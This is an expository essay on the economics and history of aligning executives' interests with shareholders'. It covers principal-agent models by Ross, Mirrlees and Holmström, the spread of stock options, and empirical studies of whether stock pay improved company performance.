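*On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition of the firm* (Gindis, 2020) traces Jensen and Meckling's paper to an invitation from Karl Brunner, a colleague at Rochester. Brunner ran a seminar in Interlaken, Switzerland, where American economists debated with more left-leaning Europeans, and he wanted a provocative lecture in the spirit of Milton Friedman. Friedman had argued in the *New York Times Magazine* in 1970 that executives are agents of the stockholders and are responsible for making profits. Jensen and Meckling agreed and set out to put his argument into the language of economics. They found they could not honestly say that companies do maximize profits, since a company consists of people who each have their own aims.

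They finished a draft in 1973 and tried it on their colleagues before going to Interlaken in 1974. It went badly, and Meckling told Jensen afterwards that they "sure didn't sell that one". Some of the audience accused them of plagiarizing Armen Alchian, who had made similar points about conflicts inside firms at a 1968 symposium they had both attended. The accounting scholar George Benston said that accountants had been discussing the same thing for decades under the name of stewardship.

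The reception was no better at Chicago in 1975, when Jensen told the finance workshop that a chapter by two of its members, Eugene Fama and Merton Miller, was wrong to treat a company's mix of debt and shares as irrelevant to its value. By his account, "they hated it". The *Bell Journal of Economics* then rejected the paper, but Fama got hold of a copy and, without being asked, accepted it for the *Journal of Financial Economics*, which Jensen had helped to found. The journal published it in October 1976.

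These stories come largely from interviews that Jensen gave decades later. Gindis finds them incomplete because they leave out the campaign by the lawyer Ralph Nader and others to make large corporations answer to the public. Jensen and Meckling called the firm a "legal fiction" that links contracts between individuals, and they thought it misleading to ask whether it has social responsibilities. Gindis reads this as a reply to Nader's side, which makes the paper part of a political argument as well as a theory of incentives.

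### When do owner and manager want the same risks?

Jensen and Meckling assumed that owners and managers would find the best available contract and studied the consequences. Mathematical economists tried to find that contract. In *The Economic Theory of Agency*, Ross (1973) described an agent who chooses an action without knowing how luck will affect the result, and is paid a fee that depends on the result. The principal chooses the fee that suits her best, knowing how the agent will respond.

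The agent in Ross's model doesn't mind work and cares only about his fee, so he and the principal can disagree only about which risks to take. Ross asked when a fee would remove even that disagreement. Suppose that doubling an income is worth the same to each of them, whatever the income was before, and that the agent gets a tenth of the proceeds. Any venture that might double or halve her income might do the same to his, so they always agree on which ventures to choose. Ross called this condition similarity. It holds when the principal's satisfaction from what she keeps is a straight-line function of the agent's satisfaction from his fee. He showed that a fee can both meet this condition and share risk efficiently only if it is a fixed sum plus a fixed share of the proceeds, and only for a limited family of attitudes to risk.

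Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes Ross as asking when the two parties' preferences are "perfectly aligned". This sense of "aligned" is narrower than the one most people have in mind, because Ross's agent has no wish to avoid effort.

### The two constraints

Mirrlees supplied the missing conflict in the mid-1970s by making effort both costly to the agent and invisible to the principal. Let *e* be the manager's effort and *C*(*e*) what it costs him, let *x* be the profit, and let *w*(*x*) be the pay that the contract promises for that profit. His satisfaction from the pay is *u*(*w*(*x*)), and *E* stands for the average over everything that luck might do. The contract has to satisfy the same two conditions as a mechanism. For participation, he must be at least as well off as in his next best job, which gives him *U*₀:

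*E*[*u*(*w*(*x*)) | *e*] − *C*(*e*) ≥ *U*₀.

For incentive compatibility, the effort the owner wants must also be his own best choice:

*E*[*u*(*w*(*x*)) | *e*] − *C*(*e*) ≥ *E*[*u*(*w*(*x*)) | *e*′] − *C*(*e*′) for every other effort *e*′.

The owner looks for the contract that leaves her the most profit among those that meet both conditions.

Sometimes the second condition costs the owner nothing. If the manager is indifferent to risk, she can in effect rent him the company. He pays a fixed sum, keeps all the profit and works exactly as hard as is worthwhile. The condition also costs her nothing if slacking can be proved from the profit. Suppose hard work brings in $2 million and luck adds anything from $0 to $1 million. Any profit below $2 million then proves that he slacked, so she can pay a flat wage and threaten to take it away in that case.

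Normally a poor result is only evidence of slacking. If the manager can either work hard or coast, the best contract satisfies

1/*u*′(*w*(*x*)) = *λ* + *μ*[1 − *f*ₗ(*x*)/*f*ₕ(*x*)],

where *f*ₗ(*x*) and *f*ₕ(*x*) measure how likely profit *x* is if he coasts and if he works hard. An extra dollar is worth *u*′ to him, and this falls as he gets richer, so the left side rises with his pay. The numbers *λ* and *μ* are positive and come from the two constraints. He therefore earns more than a flat wage would give him when the result is likelier under hard work, and less when it is likelier under coasting.

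Holmström points out that this is odd, because the owner sets pay like a statistician inferring whether the manager worked, even though she already knows that he did. She designed the contract to make him work. She must still cut his pay after a bad year that she knows was bad luck, because he would work less hard if he expected her to forgive him. The mediator in Myerson's trading example faces the same difficulty when she has to block a sale that both traders want.

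Pay need not even rise with profit. If a company does either very well or very badly depending on the economy, a middling profit may mean that the manager slacked in good times, while a somewhat lower profit may mean that he worked hard in bad times. The formula then pays him more for the lower profit.

### Which signals should pay depend on?

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, used this reasoning to determine when a contract should also depend on something the owner can observe besides profit, such as a supervisor's report or the weather. He proved that using this second signal can make both parties better off if, and only if, it adds information about the agent's effort to what profit already reveals. Steven Shavell independently proved part of the same result.

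His example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it fails. The machine also contains a part that the repairman cannot influence. If the owner can find out which part failed, she should use that information to set his pay. Suppose the parts in the repairman's care last 100 days on average at the level of effort she wants. Under Holmström's formula, he should earn the same if the other part fails after 50 days as if a part in his care fails after 150 days.

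The principle also explains when a signal should not count. Careful drivers have fewer accidents, but suppose care does not affect how much damage an accident does. The size of the repair bill then adds no evidence of carelessness beyond the accident itself. An insurer that can easily bear the risk should therefore charge the driver a fixed sum for any accident and pay the rest of the bill.

For a company manager, the most obvious extra signal is how rival companies did. He doesn't control their profits, but they help the owners judge how much of his own result was luck. If he had a poor year but every rival did worse, that is evidence that he managed well. This is the standard argument for judging managers against their industry. Holmström cautions that oil executives should not be wholly protected from changes in the oil price, because they have to decide how much to invest in response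 to it.

Even a very unreliable signal has some value if it is informative and free. The theorem does not show how much, so an owner who has to pay for the signal may reasonably go without it.

### How large should the manager's share be?

The general theory can produce strange contracts. Suppose luck follows the normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of $1 million a year, and hard work adds $1 million to average annual profit. Profit will fall at least $3 million below the coasting average about once in 740 years if the manager coasts, but only about once in 32,000 years if he works hard, so such a bad year is strong evidence that he coasted. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, written in 1975) showed that contracts can sometimes come as close as one likes to the ideal result. In this example, the owner would pay a flat wage and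 threaten a severe punishment if profit fell below some very low level. The lower she sets that level, the less often a hard-working manager is punished.

Nobody pays managers this way, and the scheme works only if the manager learns nothing about the results until the year is over. If he can watch them come in, he will relax once disaster is out of reach. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that when the manager keeps adjusting his effort, the best contract can be as simple as a fixed wage plus a constant share of the result. Each extra dollar of profit then adds the same amount to his pay. Their proof assumes, among other things, that his dislike of risk does not change as he gets richer.

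The best share is easy to derive. Let profit be *x* = *e* + *ε*, where *ε* is luck with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The manager receives *a* + *bx*, and effort costs him ½*ce*². His pay has a variance of *b*²σ², and bearing this risk is as bad for him as losing ½*rb*²σ² for certain, where *r* measures his dislike of risk. The contract is therefore worth

*a* + *be* − ½*ce*² − ½*rb*²σ²

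to him. One more unit of effort brings him *b* and costs him *ce*, so he works until *e* = *b*/*c*. The fixed wage *a* has no effect on this choice. The owners set *a* just high enough for him to accept the job, which means that they end up paying for his effort and for the risk he bears. What remains for them, apart from the value of his next best job, is

*b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − ½*rb*²σ².

This is largest when 1/*c* − *b*/*c* − *rb*σ² = 0, which gives

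*b* = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²).

With *r* = 2, *c* = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the best share is one half. If profit is measured in millions of dollars, other shares give the following results, in thousands of dollars.

| Manager's share | Extra profit from his effort | Cost to him of the effort | Cost to him of the risk | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 250 | 31 | 31 | 188 |
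| 50% | 500 | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| 75% | 750 | 281 | 281 | 188 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

A 100 per cent share of the profit aligns the manager's incentives completely. Like a division in the Groves scheme, he gains a dollar whenever the company does, and he works twice as hard as he does for half the profit. But the owners are no better off than if they had paid a flat wage and he had made no effort. If he didn't mind risk, they could cut his fixed wage by $500,000 in return for the larger share. Because the risk is as bad for him as losing that amount, they cannot cut it.

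*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains that pay both rewards work and determines who bears risk. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they can bear risk more easily than a manager whose income depends on one. Giving the manager a larger share of the company's results therefore moves risk to the person less able to bear it.

If the owners could see the manager's effort, they would pay him a flat wage, require the effort that produces the full $1 million of extra profit, and keep $500,000 after compensating him. Because they can't see it, the best contract leaves them with $250,000. Half of the difference is the cost of the risk he bears, and the other half is the value lost because he works less. The owners bear this loss even though the contract is the best one possible and everybody keeps to it.

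Better information reduces the loss. If half of the variance in profit comes from conditions that affect the whole industry, and the owners can remove that half by comparing the company with its rivals, σ² falls to 0.25. The best share then rises to two thirds, and the owners keep about $333,000. If profit instead becomes noisier and σ² rises to 2, the best share falls to a fifth.

The formula alone cannot determine how much of a giant company its chief executive should own, because the answer depends on how much one person's work adds to profit in a large organization, which is hard to measure. Suppose a company is ten times as large and luck moves its profit by ten times as many dollars, so that σ² is 100 times as great. If the manager's effort adds no more profit than before, his best share falls from one half to about one per cent. But if his effort also adds ten times as much profit,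 his best share is still one half. The model also assumes that the manager has only one task and can raise profit only by working harder at it.

### Did agency theory grow out of mechanism design?

Textbooks often teach agency theory and mechanism design together. Eric Rasmusen's chapter *Moral Hazard* (1999), for example, lists both among models in which one person knows more than another. However, the papers themselves give little support to the idea that agency theory grew out of Hurwicz's programme.

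Jensen and Meckling's long reference list includes Alchian, Friedman, Berle and Means, and Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could trade in markets instead. It does not include Hurwicz, Vickrey, Clarke or Groves. Jensen and Meckling say they drew on the theories of property rights, agency and finance. They cite Ross and Robert Wilson for the theory of agency, but observe that most of that literature is about how contracts ought to look, whereas they wanted to explain the arrangements people actually make.

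The mathematical papers draw on different sources, mostly from the economics of insurance. Ross cites Kenneth Arrow on risk, Karl Borch on reinsurance and Wilson on how members of a syndicate should share a gamble. Holmström's 1979 article builds on Mirrlees and cites several of the same works. Neither cites Hurwicz, Vickrey or Groves. But Ross does cite Marschak and Radner's theory of teams, which was also Groves's starting point, so the two subjects shared at least one source.

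The study of hidden actions and the study of private information came together through shared methods and people. Mirrlees's 1971 work on income tax, which dealt with a government that cannot observe people's ability, introduced a technique that later developed into the revelation principle. Holmström wrote his doctorate at Stanford under Wilson, then joined a small department at Northwestern University. According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, the department also hired Milgrom, another of Wilson's students. Myerson then defined incentive compatibility in a way that covered both hidden actions and private information.

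Hurwicz, who worked on mechanism design, also studied contracts. In 1978 he and Leonard Shapiro asked why landowners and tenant farmers so often split the harvest equally. They showed that an equal split can make sense if the landowner knows too little about the tenant to calculate the best share and wants a rule that will not turn out too badly whatever the tenant is like.

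## How did "aligning interests" become the usual reason for paying executives in stock?

Large companies sold shares to their managers before economists had a theory of why they should, just as landowners and tenants split harvests long before Hurwicz and Shapiro explained why an equal split might make sense. Companies were selling these shares decades before the phrase "aligning interests" came into use, and they have given quite different reasons for it at different times.

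### Du Pont, General Motors and "mutuality of interest"

In 1927, the chemical company Du Pont set up the first scheme designed purely as an incentive for executives, according to Holden (2005) in *The Original Management Incentive Schemes*. It lent selected managers money to buy its shares at the market price. The loans ran for seven to ten years at a market rate of interest, and managers could repay them with dividends and bonuses. A manager who borrowed $100,000 to buy shares made $50,000 before interest if the price rose by half. If the price fell by half, he owed twice what his shares were worth, whereas an option holder could have let the option lapse.

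The bonuses depended on the company earning more than 6 per cent on its capital. Du Pont also excluded profits from its large stake in General Motors, which the managers in the scheme did not run. Holden points out that this fits the principle Holmström proved half a century later, that pay should not depend on things the agent cannot influence.

Du Pont's 1932 annual report gave the purpose of the scheme as "a distinct mutuality of interest with other stockholders". Du Pont had started the scheme in 1927, five years before Berle and Means published their book on how the interests of executives and stockholders diverge. The scheme grew out of the company's 1921 reorganization into divisions, which made the incentives of executives below the president more important by giving them many more decisions to make.

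General Motors started a similar plan in March 1930. Its managers bought $55 million of stock at $40 a share, using $50 million of borrowed money. By July 1932 the price was about $8. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, had said of managers in such schemes that "they take the profit and they take the risk". After the price fell, he wanted the company to promise to buy the shares back at $40, but two bankers on the board refused. Shareholders approved the guarantee in 1934, when the price had recovered to $39.50. The plan ended in 1937 with the price at $65, and participants received $12,595 for every $1,000 they had put in. Most of that came from bonuses and borrowing, since the share price had risen by only about 7 per cent a year.

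Other business leaders saw their duties differently. Also in 1927, General Electric's chairman, Owen Young, compared the large company to a public utility and told an audience at Harvard Business School that managers had a special obligation to the public. *The End of Managerial Ideology* (Englander and Kaufman, 2004) treats his speech as part of a creed that managers of large companies held until the 1990s.

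### Options and income tax

Du Pont and General Motors both switched to stock options in the mid-1950s. The usual explanation is the Revenue Act of 1950, which taxed the profit on qualifying options as a capital gain, at 25 per cent, when the top rate on income was over 90 per cent. Holden still finds the switch puzzling, because profits on shares that executives had bought outright already qualified for the lower rate. Options may have appealed partly because they required no loan and could not leave managers in debt, as General Motors' earlier plan had in 1932.

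Englander and Kaufman agree that companies used options in these years mainly to save their executives tax. The value of chief executives' options fell by two thirds between 1955 and 1973. At the time, the leaders of large companies claimed to be impartial experts who balanced the demands of shareholders, employees and others with a stake in the business, so they had little reason to advertise that their pay tied them to shareholders.

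### What Jensen and Meckling said about pay

People now often trace the argument for stock pay to Jensen and Meckling's 1976 paper on the founder who sells part of his company, but the word "align" does not seem to occur in it. Jensen and Meckling usually write that interests "diverge", and say incentive pay serves to "more closely identify the manager's interests with those of the outside equity holders".

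Jensen and Meckling discuss stock options only near the end, for a narrower purpose. They observe that a manager's wage contract resembles a loan to the company. He gets the same salary in a good year as in a very good one, but he may lose his job if the company goes bankrupt. Suppose a company worth $100 million can take on a project that will make it worth either $150 million or $60 million, with equal chances. The average is $105 million, so shareholders with money in many companies would want the project. A manager on a fixed salary gains nothing if it succeeds and risks his job if it fails. Options would give him a reason to accept, because they pay only when the company does well.

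Jensen and Meckling therefore suggested options as a way to correct excessive caution. That is a much narrower claim than saying options make managers want what shareholders want. Options can also make a manager too bold, as they did with the executive whose options were about to expire.

### Raiders, pension funds and "shareholder value"

*The origins and early diffusion of “shareholder value” in the United States* (Heilbron, Verheul and Quak, 2014) argues that corporate raiders, not economists, were the first to press managers hard on behalf of shareholders, in the early 1980s. The raiders were wealthy outsiders who bought shares in companies they considered undervalued and threatened to break them up. A deep recession had discredited the prevailing ideas about management, and the Reagan administration blocked attempts to regulate takeovers. Public pension funds competed with the raiders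 for the profits, and this rivalry led in 1985 to the founding of the Council of Institutional Investors, through which the funds put organized pressure on managers.

A takeover might cost a manager his job, but if he held options, he would profit from the high price a raider paid for the shares. Heilbron and colleagues conclude that the new outlook spread so quickly because managers found profitable ways to adapt.

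In a preliminary working paper, *Reconsidering the Rise of ‘Shareholder Value’ in the United States, 1960-2000*, Taylor (2015) searched a database of more than 43,000 company annual reports for the phrase "shareholder value" and its variants. The first use was in 1965, by the conglomerate Ling-Temco-Vought, but the phrase was rare until about 1983. By 1987 roughly 30 per cent of the companies were using it. The figure stayed there until 1993 and was at least 40 per cent for the rest of the decade. Heilbron and colleagues had found a similar rise in the *Wall Street Journal*, from fewer than ten articles before 1983 to more than 200 in both 1988 and 1989.

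One early user of the phrase already connected it with pay. In its 1973 report, the paper company Boise Cascade listed several ways to increase shareholder value, including paying managers according to the return on equity they achieved. Return on equity is an accounting measure, so the company was not yet proposing to tie pay to the share price.

Neither count includes the word "align". Companies could also favour shareholders without using either expression. General Electric, for example, was buying back its own shares by 1978 but did not write about shareholder value until 1994.

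Taylor uses these dates to question how much influence economists had. Before 1987, articles in the *Journal of Financial Economics* cited Jensen and Meckling's paper at most three times a year, and Taylor thinks it unlikely that the theory reached managers before it reached academics. That inference relies too much on a single journal. Murphy's *Executive Compensation* (1999) dates the general acceptance of agency theory to the early 1980s and mentions a 1984 conference on managers' pay at Rochester, where Jensen and Meckling had written their paper. But most research on executive pay came after the raiders had started. Murphy shows that economists and others published only one or two papers a year on the subject before 1985, compared with sixty in 1995.

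### $3.25 in every $1,000

The best-known research on the subject, *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990), estimated how much a chief executive's wealth changes when shareholders become richer or poorer. The estimate included salary, bonuses, options, the executive's own shares and the risk of dismissal. For every $1,000 that shareholders gained or lost, the chief executive gained or lost about $3.25.

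Such an executive has about the same incentive as someone who owns a third of one per cent of the company. If he spends $1 million of its money on an unnecessary headquarters, he loses only $3,250. Executives' existing shares gave them a stronger incentive than their pay or the risk of dismissal. But most chief executives held a trivial fraction of their companies, and that fraction had declined over fifty years. Jensen and Murphy suggested that political pressure, from the public and from within companies, kept boards from linking pay more closely to results.

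Jensen and Murphy (1990) took the argument to business readers in *CEO Incentives*, a *Harvard Business Review* article subtitled "It's Not How Much You Pay, But How". They denied that top executives were earning record salaries and bonuses, and said executives were only catching up with what their predecessors had earned in the 1930s, after a long decline. They objected that a chief executive's pay varied no more than ordinary employees' pay, and they wanted it to depend on the share price. *The MBA Myth and the Cult of the CEO*, published in Institutional Investor about three decades later, describes this as a bold claim at the time. In the journalist's summary, the point was "to better align incentives".

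The estimate of $3.25 can still mean a large sum for the chief executive of a big company. If a $5 billion company rises in value by 10 per cent, shareholders gain $500 million and the chief executive gains about $1.6 million. In *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman used fifteen years of data, including changes in the value of executives' shares and options, and found that pay was very sensitive to performance.

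Whether $3.25 is too little depends on what the executive might do. A needless headquarters costs the same at a large company as at a small one, so his restraint depends on the fraction of the cost he bears, and $3.25 in $1,000 restrains him very little. But a better strategy might add 10 per cent to the value of a company of any size. His incentive to pursue it depends on his gain in dollars, which may be large enough at a giant company. The best share of profit in the earlier formula likewise depended on how much the manager's effort could add.

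### The boom in options

In the early 1990s, options overtook salary as the largest part of chief executives' pay in every group of large American companies that Murphy examined except utilities. Between 1992 and 1996, the median pay of manufacturing chief executives rose from $2.0 million to almost $3.2 million, adjusted for inflation. The share of their pay that came from options rose from 27 to 36 per cent.

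Holden reports that the total value of options granted by S&P 500 companies grew much faster, from $11 billion in 1992 to $119 billion in 2000. Part of this growth came from share prices, which roughly tripled over the period. An option on a more expensive share is worth more, so the same number of options would have been worth about $35 billion in 2000. Most of the 2000 total must have gone to employees other than top executives, because it averaged $238 million per company, far more than the top executives were earning.

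According to Holden, the common argument for this growth is that options helped align managers' incentives with those of shareholders. But two rules also made options attractive, regardless of their effect on incentives.

The first was a 1993 tax law that barred public companies from deducting more than $1 million a year of each top executive's pay from their taxable profit. Congress made an exception for pay that depended on performance, and options normally qualified if the strike price was at least the market price on the day of the grant. At the 35 per cent corporate tax rate, a company that paid its chief executive a $3 million salary would lose a $2 million deduction and owe $700,000 more in tax. It could avoid this by paying $2 million of the total in options.

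The second rule concerned company accounts. Until the mid-2000s, a company could record the cost of an ordinary option as the market price on the grant date minus the strike price. If the two were equal, the cost was zero. Suppose a company granted a million options at the market price of $50, and investors would have paid $15 for each. The company gave away $15 million in value without reducing its reported profit. If it had given away $15 million in shares, it would have had to record the full amount as an expense. In 1993, American accounting regulators proposed making companies charge the estimated value of options against profit. Companies lobbied hard against this and the Senate voted to oppose it, so the regulators settled for letting companies give the figure in a note to their accounts. The rule also gave companies a reason to want a grant date when the share price was low, and some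 later falsified the date.

### Which explanation fits best?

Murphy later wrote in ProMarket that many people credit the *Harvard Business Review* article with the explosion in option grants. He and Jensen mainly blamed the unintended consequences of what Congress had done. They had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, since they had written the article. The 1993 law may have sped up the growth, but it cannot have started it, because options were already overtaking salaries in the early 1990s and Murphy's own survey cites evidence that option pay had been growing since the early 1980s.

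The accounting rule cannot explain the timing either, because companies had followed it since the 1970s. But it helps explain why they chose options over shares and gave options to so many people. An employee several levels below the chief executive can do almost nothing to move a large company's share price, so agency theory gives little reason to pay him in options. If options appear to cost nothing, though, the company has little reason not to grant them widely.

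It also helps to explain why boards ignored one of the theory's main lessons. Holmström's result implies that pay should filter out luck that affects the whole industry. A company could do this by letting the strike price rise and fall with an index of its rivals' shares. Murphy found almost no option plans that measured executives against other companies in any way, although Du Pont had come closer to Holmström's principle in 1927, before the theory existed. An option with a moving strike price would have lost the favourable accounting treatment, so a company would have had to report it as a cost even though it made incentives more precise.

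The campaign by raiders and pension funds fits the dates better. It explains why companies began to stress the share price in the 1980s, but not why they preferred options to loans of the kind Du Pont had made. The tax and accounting rules explain that choice well. Agency theory seems to have mattered most as a justification. According to Englander and Kaufman, managers gave up their older belief in balancing everyone's claims after the new system of pay was established, and then adopted ideas about property rights that financial economists had already worked out. If that is right, the theory's appeal to managers was at least as much a result of the new pay as a cause of it.

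### What companies told their shareholders

Companies have to explain new pay plans to shareholders in the proxy statement, which they send out before the annual vote. Zajac and Westphal (1995), in *Accounting for the Explanations of CEO Compensation*, used fifteen years of these statements to study the reasons companies gave for new long-term incentive plans. These plans typically pay executives only if the company meets profit targets over three to six years.

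Earlier in the period, companies most often said they needed the plan to keep talented leaders. By the mid-1980s, they were more likely to say it would tie the chief executive's wealth to the shareholders', which Zajac and Westphal call the agency explanation. More than 90 per cent of the companies that gave a reason gave one or both of these and no other. The plans did not differ in any way that would account for the different explanations.

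The aluminium company Alcoa gave an agency explanation in its 1988 proxy statement, saying that it was putting more of its managers' pay "at risk" to increase their "personal financial identification with interests of the Company's stockholders". This passage is very close to Jensen and Meckling's wording of 1976 and does not yet mention alignment. By 1994 the newer word was familiar enough for Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, to write of companies that "pursue alignment between CEO and shareholder interests" without explaining the term.

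Some companies only appeared to align their executives' interests with those of shareholders. Among 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades, a substantial number adopted incentive plans and then made little or no use of them. This was especially common where the chief executive was powerful or the company had done badly. The first companies to adopt such plans were more likely to use them, while later adopters often seemed to want the appearance of aligning interests.

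An unused plan is attractive to an executive because a plan the company actually used would make his pay less certain. If the announcement alone reassures shareholders, he can keep the safer pay.

Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, tested whether the announcement was enough. They followed 408 large and medium-sized companies, which adopted 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991. For 95 of the plans, the company announced awards at once, which averaged 26 per cent of total pay. For the other 102, it announced none then or in any later year of the study. Three students read the proxy statements and found an agency explanation in about half of them.

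Westphal and Zajac then measured each company's excess return, meaning the return on its shares beyond what investors would expect from shares of similar risk. The table gives the averages, in per cent, for four periods around the day the company mailed its proxy statement.

| Period | Used plan, agency explanation | Unused plan, agency explanation | Used plan, no agency explanation | Unused plan, no agency explanation |
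|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2.15 | 2.83 | 1.44 | 1.37 |
| 11 days | 2.31 | 2.44 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 31 days | 2.19 | 2.04 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 391 days | 2.31 | 2.53 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Number of plans | 44 | 53 | 51 | 49 |

Investors reacted about equally to plans that companies used and plans that they did not. Over eleven days, the excess return was 2.44 per cent for unused plans with an agency explanation and 1.16 per cent for unused plans without one. Companies that gave another reason for the plan, such as keeping talent, had no statistically significant gain.

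Investors may have assumed at first that awards would follow. But the average gain had not disappeared by the end of the longest period, after the next year's proxy statement would have shown that there were still no awards.

The difference between 2.44 and 1.16 may be less certain than it looks. Westphal and Zajac report t-statistics, which compare a difference with its margin of uncertainty, of between 8.69 and 11.98, and anything above about 2 would usually count as significant. The figure of 8.69 is correct if the standard deviations in their results measure the spread among individual companies. But for the eleven-day returns, these standard deviations are about 0.7 percentage points, which would be remarkably narrow for individual shares. Their description of the method suggests that the standard deviations instead measure the uncertainty in each group's average. In that case, the eleven-day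 difference of 1.28 points has a standard error of about 0.97 and could easily be chance. The finding does not depend on this comparison alone, because a separate regression, which allowed for the board's power, earlier option grants and the year of adoption, also showed a stronger reaction to plans with an agency explanation.

The plans also seemed to protect chief executives from other reforms. Pension funds wanted companies to stop letting the same person serve as chief executive and chair of the board, since the board is supposed to supervise the chief executive. Westphal and Zajac estimated that if a company had adopted an unused plan in the previous three years, its odds of separating the two jobs were less than half what they would have been without a plan. If it had also given an agency explanation for the plan, they were about a seventh. The pattern could also arise because powerful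 chief executives are more likely both to leave plans unused and to resist such changes. Westphal and Zajac adjusted for several measures of the board's power, but probably could not capture all of it.

The language may even affect how much executives earn. Shin and You (2017), in *Pay for Talk*, studied letters to shareholders from 334 American companies and found that chief executives who used more of the language of shareholder value received higher pay, especially where shareholder activism was strong. They argue that boards think better of chief executives who talk this way. However, pressure from activists could explain both the language and the pay. It might lead chief executives to write the kind of letter activists want to read, and lead boards to move more of their pay into stock and raise the total to compensate them for the risk.

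## Did stock pay make executives serve shareholders better?

Stock and options tied executives' fortunes more closely to the share price. In *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, Hall and Liebman estimated how much a chief executive's pay, including gains and losses on his shares and options, changes when the company's value changes by one per cent. NBER's *CEO Pay is Linked to Firm Performance Via Stock Options* (1998), a summary of their work, gives the figure as 1.2 per cent in 1980 and 3.9 per cent in 1994. So if a company became 10 per cent more valuable, its chief executive's pay rose by about 12 per cent in 1980 and about 39 per cent in 1994. Salary and bonus alone rose by only about 2 per cent for the same gain in value, so they explain little of the link.

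Executives could also lose money when their shares in the company fell in value, as almost a quarter of the chief executives in the study did in 1994, a mediocre year for the stock market.

Executives therefore had a stronger reason to raise the share price in 1994 than in 1980. It is much harder to find out whether they ran their companies better as a result.

### Companies whose managers own more

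The obvious test is to compare companies whose managers own a lot of stock with companies whose managers own little. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, did this using 1980 data on 371 of the largest American industrial companies. They measured success by Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by the cost of replacing its plant and inventories. A high Q suggests that investors see something valuable besides the physical assets, such as patents or good management. The companies' average Q was 0.85.

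As the board's combined stake rose from zero to 5 per cent, Q rose by about 0.06 for each percentage point. Between 5 and 25 per cent, Q fell by 0.016 per point, which cancelled the earlier gain. Above 25 per cent, Q rose again, by 0.008 per point.

Morck and his colleagues explained this with two opposing effects. Managers who own more of the company bear more of the cost of their own waste, as Jensen and Meckling had argued, but they also become harder to remove. The second effect may be stronger when managers own between 5 and 25 per cent. Above that, they are probably already safe from any challenge, so only the first effect keeps growing.

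The evidence for this pattern is fairly thin. Morck and colleagues admit that they had little theoretical reason to divide the companies at 5 and 25 per cent, and they did so mainly because those points fitted the data best. The board owned more than half the stock in only 14 of the companies. Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017), in a survey also called *Executive Compensation*, report that most later studies found that value rises with ownership when stakes are small, but several found no relationship.

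Even a firm correlation would not show that managers' ownership makes companies more valuable. Managers may own more of young, fast-growing companies, which investors value highly for their prospects. When Morck and his colleagues controlled for workforce growth, the gain in value per percentage point of ownership, for stakes below 5 per cent, fell from 0.062 to 0.050. A board that expects good years may also grant more stock, and an executive who knows about a promising product may be more willing to accept stock as pay.

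Comparing companies can also be misleading if they already set pay well. Take the earlier model, in which the best share of profit for a manager depends on how much luck affects the results, and suppose two companies have each chosen the best share. At the first, luck has a variance of 0.25, so the manager gets two thirds of the profit and the owners end up about $333,000 better off than with a flat wage. At the second, luck has a variance of 2, so the manager gets a fifth and the owners gain $100,000. The company that gives its manager a larger share has the larger gain for owners, but if the second company raised its manager's share to two thirds, it would have to pay him so much for bearing the risk that its owners would be $444,000 worse off than with a flat wage.

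### Grants that follow a calendar

Researchers would ideally hand out options at random. Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend found something close to this in 2017, because many companies set option grants several years at a time. Some plans give an executive the same number of options every year, and others give options worth the same amount each year.

Suppose two executives in the same industry each receive options worth $1 million this year, and share prices across the industry then rise by 30 per cent. Next year, the executive on the fixed-number plan gets options worth $1.3 million, while the one on the fixed-value plan still gets $1 million. Neither executive caused the rise, and the companies chose the plans before it happened. Shue and Townsend also used the jump in value that usually comes when one fixed-value plan ends and the next begins.

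In both comparisons, more options led executives to take more risk. Shue and Townsend estimated that a 10 per cent increase in the value of new options made the company's share price between 2.8 and 4.2 per cent more volatile, largely because the company borrowed more. The effects on performance were mixed. Jensen and Meckling had suggested options as a remedy for overcautious managers, and these results are good evidence that options make managers bolder. Whether shareholders benefit depends on whether the managers were too cautious to begin with.

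Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner used a change in accounting rules to study how executives behave when they can exercise their options sooner. From 2005 or 2006, depending on when their financial year ended, American companies had to count the cost of options that executives could not yet exercise. Some companies avoided the charge by letting executives exercise them early. The end of a company's financial year has little to do with its investment opportunities, so comparing companies that came under the rule at different times is reasonably fair. Edmans and colleagues report that companies that allowed early exercise cut spending on research and equipment, and that their share prices rose at first and then fell. Executives who could sell sooner apparently cared less about the long term.

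These studies show that executives respond to the details of their pay, but not that stock pay as a whole has made companies more valuable. No experiment has settled that question. A research review described by Carrier Management (2024) found that bonuses predicted a slightly higher return on assets in the following year but no higher stock return. However, investors who expect a pay plan to work will bid up the shares immediately, so a real benefit may not appear in the next year's stock return.

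Fixed-value plans also weaken incentives, because they give executives more shares after the price falls. If a company grants $5 million of stock a year and its share price falls from $50 to $25, the executive gets 200,000 shares instead of 100,000. If the price then returns to $50, the grant is worth $10 million. Xu, Ye and Zhang found in *Value-Based CEO Equity Grants* that companies often set grants this way, and that doing so weakens the link between stock performance and pay and slows investment in research and development.

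### Awards of $100 million or more

Between 2016 and 2022, some boards made exceptionally large grants. Airbnb's chief executive, for example, was to receive 12 million shares in ten equal parts, the first if the share price reached $125 and the last if it reached $485. David Larcker, Amit Seru and Brian Tayan of Stanford examined 40 awards worth at least $100 million each in *How Do CEO Mega Grants Pay Out for Companies and Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

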